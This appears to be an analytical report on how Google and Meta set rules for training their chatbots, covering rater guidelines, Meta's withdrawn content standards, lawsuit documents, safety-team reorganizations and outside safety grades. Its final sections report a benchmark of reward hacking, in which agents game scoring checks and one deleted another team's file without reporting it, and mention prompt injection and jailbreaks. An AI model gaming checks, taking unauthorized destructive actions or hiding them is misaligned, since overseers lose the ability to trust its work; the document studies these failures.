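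Google's own employees worked under different rules when they rewrote Bard's answers that February. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Search, sent them the instructions. Search Engine Land reports that they were to keep an "unopinionated, neutral tone", make no presumptions about people based on race, religion or politics, and avoid describing Bard as a person. According to 9to5Google, the ten best contributors from Raghavan's division would get to share their feedback with him directly, which no contractor could do. Raghavan's role in sending the instructions is good evidence that a product executive controlled the rules for example answers, although someone else may have drafted them.

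Accenture's staff also wrote example answers. They might write a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare one day and debug code another, and they had to file as many answers as possible. For a short time Accenture had them review obscene and graphic prompts. That project ended abruptly for the US team after one worker complained to human resources, but some colleagues in Manila continued to work on Bard. DeepMind had spared Sparrow's raters some of this work, which may have made the training less effective. Somebody has to read unpleasant material to produce good safety data, and a complaint in one country can shift that work to another.

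### Do the ratings train the model?

Google has tended to play down the ratings. It told Alba that they "don't directly impact the output of our models", and that workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation. It made a similar statement to Engadget in December 2024, adding that ratings in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work.

Google's own description of the training gives ratings a larger role. In *An overview of the Gemini app*, the July 2024 successor to Manyika's overview of Bard, Manyika and Hsiao say that Gemini's reward model is based on human preference data. Evaluators also judge the quality of answers and suggest improvements, and their feedback is used in post-training.

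The two accounts are compatible if "directly" means that no single rating changes an answer. Google's search engine works similarly. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 16,000 contract raters score search results and that Google uses the scores to test and train its rankings, though no single score changes a page's position. The overview shows that raters do more than measure the chatbot, but a reader of Google's statements to the press could easily conclude otherwise.

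Some ratings may still be used only for evaluation. In that case, a poor guideline misleads managers about the chatbot's quality but affects the model only if they change the training in response. It is unclear how much of Appen's work was of this kind. The example answers from Accenture's staff look more like training material. So do the instructions described in TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which relays a Business Insider investigation. Scale AI, which manages raters for several AI companies, had left at least seven of Google's confidential manuals in online documents that anyone with the link could open. The manuals described weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to address them. Outsiders could also edit some of the exposed Scale AI files, so in principle a stranger could have rewritten a client's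 instructions.

Manyika and Hsiao also describe policy guidelines, which Google uses both in training and in a final safety check on each draft answer. They attribute false refusals to Gemini misinterpreting these guidelines. Another possible cause is that raters marked down reasonable answers. In that case, the model would have learned what they taught it, and the fault would lie with the rule or the raters' reading of it.

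### Rating answers outside one's expertise

By late 2024 many of Gemini's raters worked for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Its raters could originally skip a question if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, says Google changed the rule that December. After that, raters had to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

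One rater objected that the point of skipping had been to pass a question to "someone better". The formula for the reward gap shows how the change could shrink the difference in score between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose experts pick the correct one of two medical answers 90 percent of the time, and people without medical knowledge do so 50 percent of the time. If only experts rate the answers, the correct one should score 2.20 points higher. If half of the ratings come from the other group, 70 percent of all ratings favor the correct answer and the gap shrinks to 0.85. The correct answer still scores higher, but a more pleasing style can outweigh correctness more easily. Raters who trust the more confident answer would do more damage than raters who guess.

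Google replied that the change need not make Gemini less accurate, because a person who can't judge the medicine can still judge the formatting. This is a fair answer if Google records the two judgments separately, or gives less weight to ratings with a note. If it combines them into one preference, a rater who prefers an answer for its formatting also endorses the dose it gives. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new test of whether a model's answers agree with the material it has received. The test can reveal some errors, but it doesn't correct the ratings.

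Relations with the raters got worse in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that in February the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of illegally stopping raters from discussing their pay, and of firing one who had started such conversations. The union said GlobalLogic managed around 1,800 people who rated, labeled and trained for Google's AI products. AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs there in September, after several had complained about pay and conditions. *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (Slashdot, 2025) quotes Google as saying that they worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not Alphabet.

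*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, describes complaints including time pressure, inadequate training and unclear performance standards. The union has an interest in describing conditions as bad, but the complaints match what Google's raters told Alba two years earlier. These conditions also affect data quality, because a rater who fears dismissal is less likely to report that a guideline makes no sense.

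### Meta's Content Risk Standards

Meta's rules are better known because Reuters obtained a copy. Reuters' August 2025 report, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, describes a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". In it, Meta defined which chatbot behavior its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its generative AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

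Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, though they prohibited some kinds of sexual description. Chatbots could also write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech, and could write false stories about public figures if the text included a disclaimer. They could not encourage anyone to break the law or give definitive medical, legal or financial advice with words such as "I recommend".

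For images, the rule writers sometimes pair an acceptable example with an unacceptable one. If a user asked for a topless image of the singer Taylor Swift, the chatbot could instead show her holding an enormous fish. These pairs are much like the comparisons used to train a reward model, with the preferred answer already marked.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called those examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the new version.

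Senator Edward Markey, who had already urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, called the inclusion of the passage "inexplicable" in a letter to the company. The passage set out a rule and its limits, which makes it hard to dismiss as a drafting mistake. Still, reviewers could have overlooked it in 200 pages, and approval of the whole document doesn't prove that the chief ethicist read every example.

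Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled by some of the other permissions. She told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from a company producing it itself. Meta had long written rules for what other people may post, and a rule that makes sense for that purpose can be far too permissive for text that the company's own product generates.

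According to the standards, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In preference training, if two answers both count as acceptable, raters have to choose between them on other grounds, such as which is more engaging. A permissive standard can therefore let a harmful answer win even though no rule favors it. However, Reuters did not publish any ratings, so it is unproven that any rater applied the withdrawn passages to training data.

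The evidence about Meta's contractors is firmer. They work through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that supply human reviewers, and read people's real conversations with Meta's chatbots. Smith (2025) reports that four of them said users' unredacted names, phone numbers and email addresses appeared more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Meta says in its description of its training data that the labels it may apply include safety labels and human ratings.

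In September 2025 Meta tightened the contractors' guidelines. According to TechBriefly (2025), which cites documents obtained by Business Insider, the new version bars any content that enables, encourages or endorses child sexual abuse. It also bars advice about intimacy for minors, and romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. These rules are better evidence about training than the Content Risk Standards because they were for people who train the model, while the Standards also covered other work. Meta changed the rules within weeks of a scandal, but correcting what a model has already learned takes longer.

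### The New Mexico court documents

In January 2026, New Mexico released documents from its attorney general's lawsuit against Meta. The documents show some of the arguments behind the company's policies. Safety staff objected to chatbots that Meta was building for companionship, including romantic and sexual conversation, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report published by DZRH News. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that play minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them.

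Zuckerberg seems to have accepted that point. In a February message, an employee relayed his view that adults should not have such chatbots, and that at least younger teenagers should not have explicit conversations. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to emphasize choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.

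Safety staff had less success with parental controls. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that GenAI's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentions romantic chatbots that Meta would make available to users under 18. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* gives the same account but relies on Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, also thought Meta's approach was unwise and asked whether the company really wanted its products known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

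The filing contains nothing written by Zuckerberg. Its accounts of his views come from employees' messages and meeting notes that the state selected. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits to protect minors. Stone is right about some of the limits, but his reply doesn't address the refusal of parental controls. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it could finish a new version.

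All of this is evidence about product policy. Parental controls and age limits determine who can use a chatbot and for what, and Meta can change them without retraining the model. An instruction to be less restrictive could well have ended up in the rules for contractors, since Meta wrote its standards for training as well as for building products. But none of the messages connects the February meeting to a passage in the Content Risk Standards or to any rating.

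In spring 2026 New Mexico asked for a court-appointed child safety monitor, paid for by Meta, for at least five years. According to Fortune (2026), the monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems, publish reports and receive confidential reports from employees. A safety specialist who had lost an argument with GenAI's leaders could then have told someone outside the company. Meta replied that the demands infringed on parents' rights and stifled free expression, and that singling out one company was misguided when teenagers use hundreds of other apps.

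### Researchers, policy staff and product managers

Researchers had the clearest authority over rater guidelines in the early projects. DeepMind's team wrote Sparrow's rules, and the team that built Llama 2-Chat designed the instructions for its raters. By 2025, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff were approving the standards for its chatbots. The legal and policy staff may not have taken this job from researchers, because a chatbot inside Instagram raises legal questions that a downloadable model doesn't. The approvals also don't show who drafted the rules, and the engineering staff who gave them may have included people who trained the models.

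Meta's policy staff had real influence but not the final say. Sinha and Davis could argue for a limit, and they apparently got their way on romantic chatbots that play minors. When they disagreed with the product group about how strict to be, GenAI's leaders could end the argument by citing the chief executive. Even Clegg, who ran global policy, appears in the documents as having doubts but no veto.

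Google's arrangements are harder to judge because no leaked guideline names the people who approved it. Raghavan's instructions for Bard suggest a role for product managers, while policy experts and engineers wrote many of the safety questions for Gemini. In their overview, Manyika and Hsiao thank the app team, Google DeepMind, Trust and Safety, and Google Research but don't say which of them wrote the policies. All four may have contributed, in which case it matters who decides when they disagree about what a rater should prefer.

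Raters are also becoming less important in interpreting the rules, now that Google has models apply its policy text and Meta trains Muse Spark on written principles. A passage like the one Meta withdrew in 2025 could be used in training before any rater could question it.

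## Did safety researchers gain or lose influence, and did it affect the products?

Safety staff at both Google and Meta now have more influence over training data than they had in 2022, but little independent power over releases. Someone who writes the rules for raters, for example, may have no say in when the company releases the model. It is much harder to tell whether this shift made the chatbots safer, because both companies changed their models, methods and tests while they were reorganizing.

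### Objectives, data, evaluation and release

A safety researcher might notice that a chatbot recommends drug doses too confidently. Influence over the training objectives would let her have the reward penalize doses that no source supports. Influence over the data would let her add several thousand questions about doses, with good answers. Influence over evaluation would let her write a test and set the pass mark, and influence over release would let her hold the model back if it failed. If she had the first three but no influence over release, the company could still ship a model that fails her test. If she had influence only over release, she could stop the model but would depend on others to fix it.

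| Influence over | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Gained for safety, but shared with Gemini's main post-training group | Policy staff now help write the principles used to train Muse |
| Data | Gained | Gained |
| Evaluation | Gained until 2026, when the responsibility team left the lab | Gained a formal place in the release process |
| Release | Lost in 2023, with no clear recovery | No evidence of an independent veto at any time |

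How large the gains look depends on the starting point. Google's safety staff can do far more to train Gemini than they could to train LaMDA. But the DeepMind researchers who built Sparrow in 2022 controlled its rules, data and rewards, while their successors share control of a much bigger project. Meta did not use preference training for BlenderBot 3, so its safety staff gained influence partly because the company started doing it.

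The three groups of safety researchers also fared differently. Alignment researchers have moved closer to the training of current models at both companies. Policy staff can now influence training more directly, because models can learn from written policies without a rater interpreting each one. Responsible AI staff have the weakest position. Meta broke up their team in 2023. Google moved its Responsible AI researchers into the lab in 2024 but has said little since about what they do there.

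### What ethics staff say about product teams

Google and Meta gave much the same reason for moving safety staff closer to the people who build models. They argued that safety staff on the model team can spot problems early, change the data or the objectives, and get problems fixed before the public sees them. Critics reply that these staff then work for managers whose success depends on launches, have no independent veto, and may be afraid to object. Both arguments depend on how people behave inside the companies, which is hard to observe from outside.

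For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample is small and far from random. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, and some with worse experiences may have been too afraid to. The researchers changed the names of employees and companies, so readers can't tell which remarks, if any, are about Google or Meta. One of the four researchers worked at Google Research. They published the study in June 2023, too early to cover most of the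 reorganizations that followed ChatGPT.

The interviewees found product teams mostly friendly, but conflict arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics workers sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for work such as relabeling a faulty dataset. One former engineer said that no vice president wanted to support a team that was getting in the way of somebody's launch. Academics had publicly criticized one director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The director, who worked outside the ethics team, told the researchers he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

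Performance targets made the problem worse because employees work toward a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics is hard to express as one of them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would hurt the company more than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to convince anyone. Engineers who received tools for checking fairness asked whether the target was 80 or 85 percent. Jen Gennai mentioned the same two numbers when she told Google's reviewers what fairness score might be enough for a launch.

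The intern also had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers with little formal authority depend on colleagues they know, and every reorganization breaks up some of those relationships, even when it gives safety staff a better position. Google moved some of its safety staff on four occasions between 2022 and 2026, and Meta reorganized GenAI twice within about a month in 2025.

Ali and colleagues call AI ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to rely on persuasion to bring about change. They also use the concept of decoupling, from the study of organizations, in which a company follows its policy faithfully but gets little of the result the policy promises. Google's review of Bard is an example.

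### Does it help to join the model team?

The interviews support the claim that early access helps. Ethics workers had good experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build. But teams often came to them after training a model, when any major change meant rushing to meet the deadline. One interviewee thought talking sooner would avoid most of the resulting anger.

The leaders of Google's AGI safety team conceded in July 2026 that they had probably been slow to start working on current models. The members of the responsibility team who asked to stay in the lab evidently valued access to it. Not everyone needs the same access, however, and Google's assurance evaluators deliberately work separately from Gemini's developers.

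The second claim, that people in the team can influence data and objectives, is true of Gemini Safety, whose staff supply safety data and develop training methods. This influence may matter a great deal if example answers determine most of Gemini's safety behavior, as Google's interpretability researchers found. But the interviews suggest that it depends on who controls the budget. A safety researcher who needs 20,000 new comparisons has to get someone to pay for them. If that person is a manager with other goals, joining the team gives the researcher a better chance to ask but doesn't guarantee the money.

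Nobody has properly tested whether joining the team leads to faster correction. Llama 2's red teaming suggests that a combined team can correct faults quickly, but Meta had no separate team doing the same job for comparison. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 percent said they had made recommendations that were never carried out. A single ignored recommendation would put an auditor in that group, so the survey doesn't show how often companies ignore advice.

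### Would a separate team do better?

Managers face pressure to launch, as the critics say, but so do the executives above a separate safety team, who usually make the final decision. A separate team helps only if its leader can refuse a launch or appeal to someone who isn't responsible for the product. Product groups also don't always choose speed. GenAI, for example, held back one size of Llama 2.

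Google's safety reviewers could not stop Bard even when they were separate from the product teams, so safety staff do not seem to have lost a veto by joining those teams. The outside experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. They also criticized Meta's safety framework for giving the company's board no power over deployment decisions. This weakness is not limited to companies that moved their safety staff, since OpenAI's leaders can override that company's Safety Advisory Group.

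The evidence that people hesitate to object is stronger, but it applies to separate teams as well. Ali and colleagues interviewed an ethics worker who had started the AI ethics work at his former company. He left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to raise the alarm with no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, who worked in Google's research organization, far from any product team. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticizing the company.

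Despite these objections, a separate team has the advantage of producing its own written verdict. Two reviewers wrote a document recommending that Google block Bard, and the public eventually learned that Gennai had changed it. A specialist inside a model team might raise the same concern at a meeting, lose the argument and leave no record. Outsiders can therefore count separate teams' objections more easily, which may make those teams look more ignored, or more courageous, than specialists in the training group.

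Which arrangement prevents more harm also depends on the kind of failure. In an invented example, an average model would cause 100 harmful incidents, and safety staff inside the team prevent 40 of them. A few models also have a serious flaw that the team would overlook or accept, and each of these causes 1,000 more incidents unless an independent reviewer blocks it until the flaw is fixed. Over 25 models, the inside staff prevent 1,000 incidents. The reviewer prevents the same number if one of the 25 has the flaw, and 2,000 if two do. A company with a good record of everyday safety training might therefore still want an independent reviewer as well as safety staff inside the team.

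### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without its model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report for every major release more powerful than existing models. Each report was to cover safety evaluations (including tests for dangerous abilities, where disclosure was responsible), the model's limits, its effects on fairness and bias, and red-teaming results. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

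A Google spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. Google didn't answer when the reporters asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI for safety, though the British institute had evaluated earlier Gemini models. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

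Her comparison goes too far if Google tested the model before the release, as it said it did, since a report can be late even when the tests were on time. But the delay does show that whoever approved the launch did not require the report to be ready, and outsiders could not check the tests until it was published.

That spring, a research lab and a product group both disappointed people who wanted to check their work. Google's card was late even though its Responsible AI researchers had been in the same lab as the model builders for almost a year, and the app team had been there for five months. Meta's safety report for Llama 4 came from a product group, and Nolan and Kahn mention that critics found it too short and lacking in detail.

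Google did better that November, when it published a separate report on the model's most serious risks. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. It also includes an exploratory look at misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google's reporting had changed without the company moving its safety staff again. Hassabis still ran the lab, which still included the app team and the Responsible AI researchers.

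### Independent ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine companies. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to June 3. They chose their own weights and graded each company in six areas, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth zero.

| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
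| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

The individual grades only weakly support the idea that chat training is safer in a research lab than in a product group. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is smallest in safety frameworks and governance, the two areas most closely connected with who can stop a release. It is largest in information sharing and current harms. On current harms, one reviewer cited Meta's sexual-companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding related to children's safety. Some of that harm came from Meta's social networks and product decisions, so the way the company trains chatbots doesn't explain all of it.

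None of the indicators measures how much say safety researchers have in training. Some instead measure openness or agreement, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute also relies on company claims that it could not verify. In the survey, for example, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, and Meta said it had implemented most of its own.

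Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had slipped behind OpenAI in the July 2025 edition. Google DeepMind got a C that December and again in 2026, while Meta rose from a D to a D+. Meta also climbed from sixth place to fourth, but it gained one of those two places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute had meanwhile added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more internal and external testing. This is real progress in evaluation, but it is weak evidence about the training itself.

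The evidence also ends before Google's changes of August and September 2026. A lower grade in the next edition might reflect those changes, or instead a new model, a lawsuit or a different weighting by the experts.

### Cheating by Gemini models

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests the models directly. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

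Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models, cheated in 62.8 percent, the highest rate of the 20 models tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. The gap between the two Google models was more than seven times the gap between Neon and Astra.

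Twenty-five scenarios is a small number, so some of these differences could be due to chance. As a cautious check, treat each scenario as a single trial in which a model either cheats or doesn't, and ignore the repeats. The gap between the two Google models, divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), is then

$$\frac{0.628-0.080}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.628\times 0.372}{25}+\dfrac{0.080\times 0.920}{25}}} \approx 4.9$$

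Chance alone would be extremely unlikely to produce a gap that large. Smaller gaps are less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but its plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which almost reaches Neon's score.

Google's organization chart can't easily explain such a wide gap, because both models came from Google DeepMind. Two models released in November under the same leadership also differed widely. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out six days before Neon and cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice as often as Neon. Safety researchers may have contributed more to one model than to the other, which could explain the difference but wouldn't appear on an organization chart.

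There is no reason to think that Gemini cheated less because Google moved its responsibility team out of the lab. Neon appeared about ten weeks after the move, but the timing alone doesn't show that the move affected this score, and the team mainly did testing and policy work.

The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. On chemical weapons, attackers got past Neon's safeguards in 5.7 percent of single attempts, compared with 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can be ahead on one kind of safety and behind on another without any difference in its staff or departments.

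Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its results more useful than scores on a familiar public test. It also has a financial interest in the industry because it sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself.

### Other explanations for the results

Cheating shows how training methods can matter more than departments. If an agent cheats its way past one of the automatic checks that Google uses as rewards, it earns the same reward as an agent that did the work, and training may teach it to cheat again. Google's safety staff turn content policies into training examples, but those policies deal mostly with harmful answers and may not address cheating. To prevent it, safety researchers would need influence over the checks, which the people who train the model to code may control.

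Stronger models also make the effect on products harder to judge. A more capable model can follow a safety rule more intelligently, but can also find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Muse Spark often recognized tests, and a falling violation rate could mean only that a model had become better at doing so.

Competition and regulation affect companies in similar ways even when they are organized very differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Since all four companies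 retreated despite their different structures, pressure from rivals is a more likely cause than the safety team's place in any one company.

Regulation, by contrast, has pushed companies to strengthen safety, at least in their published documents. As American and European deadlines approached, five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks. One was xAI, where the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Regulation may also partly explain why Google's reporting improved from a late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro.

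Tests also change over time. In 2023, Meta measured Llama 2's violations with its own prompts and content standards, while in 2026 Gray Swan measures agents that use software, so subtracting one rate from the other would be meaningless. Even when a test keeps its name, old questions can leak into training data or become too easy to separate good models from bad ones.

Experiments that change only the safety training, such as those on Sparrow's rewards and Llama 2's safety data, are good evidence that people who control safety data and objectives can improve the product and sometimes make it worse. To measure the effect of a reorganization, a company would also have to know what data and objectives its staff would have chosen under the old arrangement.
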